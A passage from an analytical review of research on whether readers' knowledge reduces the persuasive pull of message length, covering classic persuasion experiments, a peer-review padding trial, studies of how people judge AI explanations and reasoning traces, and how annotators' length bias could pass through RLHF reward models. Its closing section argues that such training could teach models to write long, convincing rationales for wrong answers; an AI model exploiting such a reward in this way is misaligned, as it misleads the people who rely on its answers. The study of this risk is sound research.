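Some or all of the significant difference could be an effect of repetition rather than knowledge. In all eight of the high-knowledge data sets without prior attitudes, people received the message more than once. Repetition gives people more chances to take in the arguments, and it was also associated with a smaller effect of credibility. Only six of the 16 comparable data sets with less knowledge involved repetition. The average effect in those six is roughly 0.67, compared with 0.46 in the high-knowledge sets, a difference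 of about 1.2 standard errors.

The coders also assigned one level of knowledge to everyone in a data set, based largely on the topic. The analysis therefore compares familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, whereas the 1985 experiment compared people who read about the same topic. Studies of unfamiliar topics may differ in many other ways, such as how dull the messages are.

Even at face value, these results suggest that knowledge reduces the influence of a cue without removing it. Knowledgeable people without a prior attitude still found credible sources almost half a standard deviation more persuasive. The difference between the groups also shrank over time. After an average of about two weeks, the effect of credibility had fallen to 0.35 among the less knowledgeable and 0.29 among the more knowledgeable. Kumkale and colleagues expect message length to follow the same pattern, but leave this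 to future research.

### Whether knowledge makes people more responsive to arguments

The other part of the 1985 claim is that people who know more respond more to the quality of the arguments. Stiff's meta-analysis offers little support for this. Both of the predictions that failed were about knowledge. Knowledge did not change the effect of supporting information on attitudes. It did change the effect of source credibility, but not in the steady way Stiff had predicted.

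The more involved people were, the more supporting information influenced them. The influence of source credibility rose with involvement up to a point and then fell, which suggests that moderately involved people paid attention to both the source and the arguments. Stiff explains this with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's model, in which attention capacity is elastic, so people can attend to the source without attending less to the arguments. Since involvement mattered here and knowledge did not, there is reason to suspect that involvement was behind some of the 1985 results too.

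But supporting information isn't the same as argument quality. A novice might be impressed that a message contains statistics, while an expert is impressed by what the statistics show. Evidence would then have the same effect on both for different reasons, and a meta-analysis of its effect on attitudes would find that knowledge made no difference. Varying the quality of the evidence while keeping the amount constant would distinguish the two readers.

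A Purdue University dissertation supervised by Alice Eagly, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, did vary argument strength. In both its experiments, as in the Missouri one, strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones among people for whom the outcome mattered. In the first, this pattern appeared only among people who said they knew little about the topic. The same pattern appeared in the second, where the experimenter manipulated knowledge, which Wood and colleagues had only measured.

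Involvement made a difference to the people who knew least, which at first seems the reverse of what one would expect. If people need both motivation and ability to evaluate arguments, motivation should help those who have the ability.

One explanation is that the less knowledgeable people could already tell the strong arguments from the weak ones and only needed a reason to make the effort. The low-retrieval readers in the 1985 experiment evidently had this ability too, since they rated the strong message far more valid than the weak one. Knowledgeable people might evaluate the arguments whether or not the outcome matters to them, in which case raising their involvement would change little. A different explanation, preferred in the dissertation, is that knowledgeable people have firmer attitudes and are less open to influence from the message.

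If knowledgeable readers always evaluate the arguments, strong arguments should persuade them much more than weak ones at both levels of involvement. Argument strength should make little difference at either level if their attitudes are firm. The 1985 results slightly favor the first explanation, because strong arguments persuaded high-retrieval readers more than weak ones did.

Either way, the dissertation is evidence that people who know little about a topic can respond to argument quality. Giving them a reason to care may be enough, at least when a layperson can see how strong the arguments are. This conclusion doesn't extend to arguments whose flaws only a specialist would notice.

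### Experts who judged padded reviews

The best evidence about length and expertise comes from a randomised trial by Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023). *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* describes the trial, which took place at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers and meta-reviewers oversee the reviews of many papers. In the trial, 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers each read a paper similar to their own past work and rated the quality of one review of it.

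Goldberg and colleagues picked ten reviews of ten different papers and wrote a longer version of each, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They took care to add nothing useful, for instance by repeating the reviewer's summary in other sections, writing out the reviewer's answers to multiple-choice questions, and copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned each judge to one version, and the judges didn't know that the experiment was about length.

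On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect as the probability that a judge of the padded version would give a higher score than a judge of the original version of the same review, with ties split evenly. This probability was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), where 0.5 would mean no effect. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.64 would correspond to a difference of about half a standard deviation.

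The judges also rated four specific qualities, each on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Increase with padding | Probability that long beats short |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

All four increases were significant after a correction for multiple tests. Coverage rose most, perhaps because someone who skims a padded review sees plenty of text in every section. The rating for support is the most relevant to the length rule, because the judges thought the reviewers had supported their evaluations better even though the padding contained no new support. The 1985 experiment, by contrast, found no significant effect of length on how valid readers thought the arguments were.

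The judges may have had some reason to trust length. Goldberg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which accepted journal articles with longer reviews were later cited more, which could mean that longer reviews tend to be better. Reviews are also hard to judge. When two people at the conference compared the same two reviews and neither called it a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. People with such noisy impressions should give length considerable weight under the formula above. Doing so was a mistake here, but the judges couldn't have known that someone had padded the reviews.

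The trial is limited evidence about experts. The judges were specialists in the area, but most had probably not studied the particular paper, and none had reviewed it. They had volunteered, and their ratings had no consequences, so they may not have read very carefully. A judge who had reviewed the paper, or whose rating decided a prize, might have noticed the repetition and marked the review down. The effect was smaller among meta-reviewers (0.61) than among reviewers (0.65), but the gap is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence about whether more senior people are less susceptible.

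The same study also shows how a personal stake can affect people who know a subject extremely well. Authors rated reviews of their own papers, and Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs in which the same author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other people. Authors scored the favourable reviews 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale, more than twice the effect of padding. Some unfavourable reviews may have contained mistakes that only the author could recognise, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The other groups of raters showed no strong relationship between how favourable a review was and how good they thought it was.

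### Which version of the claim survives

No later experiment seems to have directly replicated the 1985 result by varying length and argument quality separately and comparing readers who differed in knowledge, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Without a replication, the claim that knowledge changes the effect of length depends on an interaction that wasn't significant in the original experiment and on analogies with other cues.

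The least plausible version of the claim is that knowledge removes the effect of length. Specialists gave padded reviews clearly higher scores, and the 1985 experiment did not show otherwise. Its confidence interval for high-retrieval readers included effects of up to 1.2 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect Goldberg and colleagues found. The claim could still hold for opinions, since rating a review may differ from changing one's mind about the environment. An expert might call a long review thorough without being any more inclined to agree with it, much as high-retrieval students thought the man with the longer message was more expert but didn't adopt his opinion. But the claim would fail for rating quality, which is closer to what annotators do.

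It is more plausible that knowledge weakens the effect. Both major theories allow for this, the formula above predicts it for sensible readers, and the 1985 averages and the results on source credibility also support it. But none of this evidence is strong, and the peer-review trial can't test the idea because it had no novices. A follow-up study could give the same ten reviews to an equal number of people from outside machine learning. With 458 people in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 points between the effects of padding on novices and on experts.

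The direct evidence best supports the view that knowledge makes readers pay more attention to argument quality, but doesn't necessarily make them rely less on length. In the 1985 experiment, the trend for argument quality was significant, while the trend for length was not. If this view is right, a knowledgeable reader may notice that an argument is bad and still be somewhat impressed by how long it is. However, the evidence comes from a single experiment in which knowledge was confounded with involvement, and Stiff's null result and the Purdue experiments suggest that the relationship is less simple.

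Knowledge probably also reduces reliance on length more when it lets the reader settle the question. A mathematician who finds a false step in a proof can reject the proof however long it is, but one who has looked for an hour without finding an error still can't be sure the proof is correct, and may be tempted to count its length in its favour.

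## How people judge long explanations and reasoning traces from AI models

Like that mathematician, annotators often have to judge answers they can't fully check. Suppose a model diagnoses a rash as ringworm. Adding "because it has a raised, ring-shaped edge" may make the diagnosis more convincing simply because a reason is there, which is an effect of presence. Stretching the same reason to a full page may add an effect of length. Replacing it with a reason that points to eczema would test whether readers respond to quality. The length rule is only about length, but most experiments on AI rationales have varied presence, and some have varied presence, length and quality at once.

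### Three lengths and three levels of confidence

The most direct evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024). In its experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two groups of 60 saw multiple-choice questions, ranging from high school to professional exam level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The other 59 people saw trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o.

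The researchers had the models write nine kinds of explanation, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the confidence level, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The table shows the median word counts.

| Model | Long | Short | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
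| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. The Bayes factor was above 100 for short explanations compared with bare statements, but that comparison tests the effect of giving any explanation rather than the effect of length. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of an effect, so these figures don't imply that having an explanation mattered more than its length.

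Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one (the AUC), which is 0.5 for someone who guesses. The AUC averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, meaning the data are about four times as likely if there is no difference. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78.

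The long explanations also contained more reasons, so this was not quite a clean test of the length rule. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The short, confident explanation was that they have the same velocity because velocity "is conserved in collisions", which it is not. The long one added that the carts have different masses, so their momentum and kinetic energy must differ. A reader who knew some physics would have good grounds for preferring the long version. But people did not discriminate better with long explanations, as they should have if the extra reasons had generally been informative.

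Showing annotators a mix of lengths may also have exaggerated the effect. A 115-word explanation probably looks thorough right after a nine-word statement, much as people felt better informed about one department store when they had read little about another. Annotators who see only long rationales might respond to length less.

Steyvers and colleagues infer that people processed the explanations shallowly and relied on cues such as length. That is plausible, but a lack of knowledge could produce the same result. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Participants also received a fixed payment, which gave them little reason to read closely, so the experiments can't separate low motivation from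 low ability.

The experiment came close to testing the 1985 claim, because participants estimated how well they would do on each topic. With GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half the questions right discriminated slightly better than the others (0.600 compared with 0.579), but there was no evidence that the difference was real. Steyvers and colleagues did not report whether self-rated knowledge changed the effect of length. Their data are public and include about 7,000 judgments from this experiment alone, so others could check. But few participants felt expert in any topic, with median estimates ranging from 30% to 45% across topics.

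Stated confidence affected people strongly, with Bayes factors above 100 at every step. When the researchers kept only the judgments where stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. Length could not help in the same way, because the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. Outside such experiments, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes length as the least portable of the confidence signals it measured.

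Confident wording may also explain some of the apparent effect of length in other studies. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI models wrote much longer and more complex messages than people paid to persuade. But complexity did not fully account for the models' persuasive advantage, and for Anthropic's Claude, words like "absolutely" and "definitely" accounted for some of it. This analysis is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if a model wrote less in the same tone.

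### Full reasoning traces

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, and their explanations were about a paragraph long. Newer models write reasoning traces that can be much longer and include false starts and revisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people judge answers that come with such traces.

They recruited high-school graduates and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are visible. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, so they had more reason to read carefully than those in the previous experiment.

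The study assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued in up to 250 words that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it

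The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, since someone who accepts answers at random will score about zero however many they accept.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
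| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown a trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. These averages don't match the researchers' statement that traces, like one-sided explanations, increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". People shown traces also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people shown two-sided explanations, which Palod and colleagues call the only kind that genuinely improves this ability. Both two-sided explanations and summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues say that only two-sided explanations did.

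"False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%), and lower with one-sided explanations (43.9%) and traces (41.9%). Palod and colleagues' claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust is therefore also at odds with their data.

The data don't establish that traces help, either. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. If we treat those judgments as independent, the 14.6-point rise is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the improvement in discrimination is only about 1.5. The 95% interval for the change in acceptance of wrong answers runs from roughly −14 to 14 points, so the study could easily have missed a harmful effect. The real uncertainty may be greater, because each person made eight judgments and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

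The study is even weaker evidence about length. The natural test is to compare the full trace with its summary, which should contain the same reasoning in fewer words. People accepted 64.5% of all answers with the trace and 58.5% with the summary, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Even a reliable gap would be hard to attribute to length, because a different model wrote the summaries and left out remarks like "But wait: Is that property always valid?", which may make a trace sound careful.

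People accepted fewer answers with two-sided explanations (57.3%) than with one-sided ones (66.0%), even though two-sided explanations could be twice as long. This gap, about 1.8 standard errors, is the opposite of what the length heuristic would suggest, presumably because half of the two-sided text argued that the answer was wrong. The objections could be rather generic. In one published example with a correct answer, they were mostly mistakes someone might have made, such as misapplying a symmetry property or forgetting a factor of ½. Objections like these could make people warier of every answer without helping them find the wrong ones. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance by 11 points for wrong answers and 6 for right ones, but the difference between those drops is well within chance.

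Which rationale works best also depends on how often the model is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same but 90% of the answers were correct, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with full traces, 66% with two-sided explanations and 59% with the answer alone. All three groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would be right 90% of the time. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is good for measuring how well people tell them apart, but it overstates the harm that a rationale that encourages acceptance would do with a reliable model.

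### Having an explanation at all

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to sources. The explanations were all roughly the same length, up to 180 words.

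Without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed more with the wrong answers to begin with because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The 4.6-point rise for wrong answers is only about 1.4 standard errors on its own, though they report no significant difference between the two rises.

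The one-sided explanations in the exam study had nearly the same effect, with rises of 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. Neither study is precise enough to show that explanations make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in both, the average rise was larger for right answers. So it seems too pessimistic to say that explanations only persuade.

However, people rated the quality of the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Without an explanation or links, the averages were 2.58 for right answers and 2.81 for wrong ones, so including an explanation raised ratings by nearly three points whether or not the answer was right.

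Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, links raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. People opened a link in about a quarter of cases, and they were more accurate when they did (60.1%, compared with 49.2%), though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Still, links may be more useful than longer explanations for readers who know little about the topic, because they offer a way to check an answer that doesn't depend on prior knowledge.

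Besides judging an answer, people can use explanations to predict how a model will answer other questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one more accurately when they also saw its explanation. An explanation that reveals a model's false belief can help with this task even if the model's answer is wrong.

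### Flaws that readers notice

In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The quality of an explanation therefore seems to affect people with no special knowledge. But the contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

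Readers need only arithmetic to notice that 213 is about half of 430, but many flaws are harder to see. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning chains and found that people who trusted a model more were less likely to detect them. Trust may have made them less careful, or they may have trusted the model because they hadn't spotted anything wrong. People often missed omissions, perhaps because they filled in the missing step themselves without realising it. Readers who know the subject well might be especially prone to this.

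Long traces can make flaws harder to find. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described traces as overly long, repetitive and badly structured, and some could not connect the premises to the conclusion when the model corrected itself midway. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), people rated R1's raw traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding. They gave better ratings to summaries and explanations of those traces, and the best ratings to step-by-step traces that a program had generated to be correct. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) appears to report the same human study.

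This complicates the length rule, which assumes that readers find length reassuring. Participants in the exam study said the rationale had helped them understand how the model reached its answer for 83.0% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of full traces. The table divides the judgments about traces by whether participants said the trace had helped them in this way.

| Opinion of the trace | Answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
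|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 86.7% | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 35.6% | 66.7% |

The published figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful, and about 56% when they didn't. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but people's acceptance rates differed by 51 points between the two cases. They may have read too much into how easily they could follow the trace. Or their decision to accept or reject the answer may have influenced their rating of the trace, since they made that decision first.

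If so many readers find traces unhelpful, length may have opposite effects on different people. Some may skim a long trace and be impressed, while others may try to follow it, get lost and become suspicious. These reactions could cancel out in an average.

### Readers who already know the answer

Before seeing the model's answer to each exam problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

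| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Full trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Summary | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

Among people who could not solve the problem, those with a full trace were 12 points more accurate than those with only the answer. Among people who said they knew the answer, those with a trace were 16 points less accurate. If long traces mainly misled novices, we would expect a pattern closer to the opposite.

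These cells are small. The overall accuracy of 53.8% with the answer alone implies that only about a fifth of those judgments, or roughly 40, came from people who said they knew the answer. By a rough calculation, the 12-point gain and the 16-point loss are each about one and a half standard errors from zero, and the difference between them is a little over two. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the contrast was chosen from a table of 15 percentages for being striking. People also reported their own knowledge, and the problems they thought they knew were probably easier. The pattern is worth testing in a larger study but is not yet established.

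*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison, using common-sense questions that nearly everyone can answer. It took 100 questions from two test sets, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and had GPT-4o write up to two sentences for and against every answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for a bedroom because it is quiet and private, and against it because people often share one. The study collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

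Supporting arguments raised the average rating of incorrect answers by almost half a point in both sets, but lowered the rating of correct answers by 0.26 points in one set and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers infer that it's only plausible. Opposing arguments lowered ratings of correct answers by more than a point and those of incorrect answers by about half a point.

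Every kind of rationale narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers. In one set, without a rationale, correct answers scored 1.8 points higher than incorrect ones. With a supporting argument, an opposing argument or both, they scored 0.9 to 1.0 points higher. In the other set, the gap shrank from 1.9 points to between about 1.0 and 1.5. Some of this may be an artefact, because the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study with different people, and incorrect answers were already rated so low that opposing arguments could not lower their ratings much. Still, exam candidates who knew the answer similarly became less accurate when they saw a trace. Rationales can give uninformed readers something to judge by, but may also make informed readers doubt what they know.

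Palta and colleagues also examined whether a rationale's length predicted how ratings changed. The coefficients for human ratings ranged from −0.0021 to −0.0042 per word, so 20 extra words would go with a drop of less than a tenth of a point. These coefficients don't show whether longer arguments were less persuasive, because the analysis gave separate results for correct and incorrect answers but not for supporting and opposing arguments. A good opposing argument lowers the rating, so a negative coefficient could mean that longer opposing arguments worked better.

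The meaning of the coefficients is also somewhat unclear. The text describes the outcome as the magnitude of the change in rating, but the table caption describes it as the change. If it was the magnitude, longer rationales moved people slightly less in either direction. Either way, arguments of one or two sentences don't vary much in length, so the study could hardly have detected the effect of a rationale several pages long.

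If length really made no difference to these readers, it may be partly because most people have relevant knowledge about common-sense questions. Someone who has lived in a house doesn't need to rely on an explanation's length to judge whether a bedroom is private. This is only a conjecture, since the study did not compare readers who knew more with readers who knew less.

Professional expertise seems to offer some protection against bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of AI explanations. Lay people deferred to the AI too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. According to the same review, nearly every type of explanation has influenced how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell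 good advice from bad. These results are compatible with the exam study, where, when shown a trace, people who said they knew the answer were still slightly more accurate than people who couldn't solve the problem (63.6% and 58.9%), even though the trace appeared to help only the second group.

Readers can sometimes check an explanation without prior knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only a model's predicted answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. The model alone scored 60%. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction still answered correctly 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation did so more often, but less than half the time.

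The published statistics suggest that this study had only 80 or 90 participants across four conditions, but a gain of 24 points is large. LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short passage, so a reader can check the explanation against the passage. Someone who reads that a chemical reaction produces a certain compound has no such passage to check. The benefit of an explanation may therefore depend less on how much the reader knows than on whether the question contains the information needed to check the explanation.

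### Varying the length of a trace

Experiments on the effect of length should vary it within one kind of rationale. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) did this for hiring decisions by showing people no AI reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. The finding in its title is mainly about the presence of reasoning rather than its length. Seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI more and make less use of knowledge the AI lacked.

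Any effect of extensive reasoning might come from the longer wait and not from the text, because a long pause can itself suggest careful thought. The words appeared at 20 per second, and people had to wait for the AI's conclusion before deciding, so 400 extra words would add 20 seconds. The researchers showed the group without reasoning a loading animation, but it lasted only as long as the brief reasoning.

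No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a trace among both experts and novices yet. Suppose novices accepted 6 points more answers with a full trace than with a shorter version, the same gap as between traces and summaries in the exam study, and experts were unaffected. An experiment would need about 8,400 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference between the groups. If each person judged 40 answers, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, this would take around 210 people, half of them experts, and more if people vary a lot in how much length sways them. Both groups would have to judge wrong answers as well as right ones, because accepting more answers after a long trace is a mistake only if the additional ones tend to be wrong.

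## From annotators' judgments to trained models

When someone misjudges an answer for their own purposes, the mistake usually goes no further. An annotator's mistake can spread, because developers use annotators' choices to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer an annotator would choose, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the 1985 claim holds for annotators, this process might teach models to write long, convincing rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones. The argument has five premises:

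1. Annotators often lack the knowledge to check the answers they judge.
2. Readers who lack knowledge lean on length.
3. Rationales can get longer without getting better.
4. A reward model learns the annotators' preference for length.
5. Training on that reward produces longer and more convincing rationales, whether or not they are correct.

Rationales can get longer without getting better. Goldberg and colleagues lengthened peer reviews by hand without improving them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of a model's statements that are true falls as its answers get longer, mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts producing speculative claims. Such claims don't help a rationale that is supposed to support one answer.

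The other premises need more evidence.

### Whether annotators can check the answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowd workers reported in AI-written text with those its authors found. The crowd workers were generally less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more when the text sounded assertive.

Annotators may have missed errors because they weren't reading closely, rather than because they lacked knowledge. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd workers' judgments of long texts. The study screened participants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing a deliberately simple and visible attention check. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed. If inattention is the main problem, shorter tasks might help more than better-informed annotators.

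In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers' ratings of supportive messages agreed poorly with trained experts' ratings and were higher on 18 of 21 components. Higher ratings wouldn't necessarily distort a reward model, because annotators who overrate every answer equally still make the same choices between answers. They would bias the model toward long answers only if annotators overrated long answers more than short ones.

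### Crowd workers and experts on long, wrong answers

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji nearly repeated the 1985 design with AI-written answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in twelve ways that varied in length (about 50 or 100 words), factual accuracy and quality of English. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. They gave pairs of these answers to 377 crowd workers, and a sample of the pairs to 20 people they call experts.

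The table shows Elo ratings for four of the twelve kinds of answer. On this scale, an answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The last two columns are differences between averages, as in the earlier tables.

| Annotators | Correct, long | Correct, short | Major errors, long | Major errors, short | Effect of accuracy | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
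| Crowd workers | 1091 | 970 | 1025 | 937 | 50 | 105 |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 892 | 832 | 234 | 97 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and the experts did the opposite. The two groups differed in how much accuracy mattered to them, but length impressed them about equally. Across all twelve kinds of answer, length added an average of 93 points among crowd workers and 154 among experts.

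Wu and Aji nonetheless describe the experts as the least biased toward length, apparently because the experts chose the longer answer least often. But the experts also declared more ties, which would lower that rate. Each expert rating rests on only about 33 comparisons and could easily be off by 50 points, so the ratings are too imprecise to conclude that the experts relied on length more than the crowd workers did, though there is also no good evidence that they relied on it less.

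This fits one interpretation of the 1985 results, that knowledge makes people respond more to quality but doesn't make them rely less on length. Yet the difference between the groups may have little to do with knowledge, and the experts may just have read more carefully. They qualified as experts by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and Wu and Aji had removed the questions that needed specialist knowledge.

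Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy. Crowd workers rated the long correct answers 93 points higher than the short correct ones, and experts rated them 140 points higher, though neither kind contained errors. This is more direct evidence that people infer quality from length than the 1985 experiment provided.

However, non-experts don't always favour length. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined 50 written justifications from experts and 50 from crowd workers who had compared long answers. The experts cited completeness as a decisive reason about twice as often as the crowd workers, who were far more likely to cite conciseness. An expert may choose the longer answer because they can see what the shorter one leaves out.

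In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece and was told to make it excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and other respects. The lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that version was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

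To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker version, which had been shorter than the better one, to be longer by about the same number of words. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They chose the better version in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% the first time. The 95% interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points.

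Yang and colleagues interpret the drop with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage that the better version gets from its quality and L is the advantage a version gets from being longer:

- before the rewrite: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the rewrite: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 points and a Q of 7.0, so L makes up about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. But L isn't purely an effect of length, since the longer rewrites may have added useful analysis. The lawyers spent a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, and half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, so they can hardly have read everything. The study also had no lay group, so it can't show whether lawyers rely on length less than other people do.

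Close knowledge of a topic may still protect annotators from being swayed by a model's rationale in other ways. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers judged long reports and then reviewed cases where a model judge had disagreed with them, with access to the model's reasons. Those whose expertise closely matched the topic and those with related expertise kept their own answers about equally often (15–17% of the time). But those with related expertise switched to the model's answer significantly more often, while the closer experts tended to treat the disagreement as subjective. The study did not vary the length of the reasons.

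If all annotators rely on length somewhat, a preference for longer answers can enter the training data whoever the annotators are, even if novices rely on length no more than experts do. Knowledge matters mainly because it leads annotators to give accuracy more weight relative to length.

### How a preference for length becomes a reward

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how often annotators will choose answer A over answer B:

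P(A chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) divides the score into a part for quality and a part proportional to length:

r = quality + ρ × length

Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over an equally long incorrect one 70% of the time, and choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when the difference is 100 words. The formula gives a correct answer 0.85 points more than an incorrect one (the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 30), and each additional 100 words adds 0.41 points (the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40). The table shows the effect of lengthening the incorrect answer.

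| Extra words in the incorrect answer | Points for extra length | Lead of the correct answer | Predicted choice of the correct answer |
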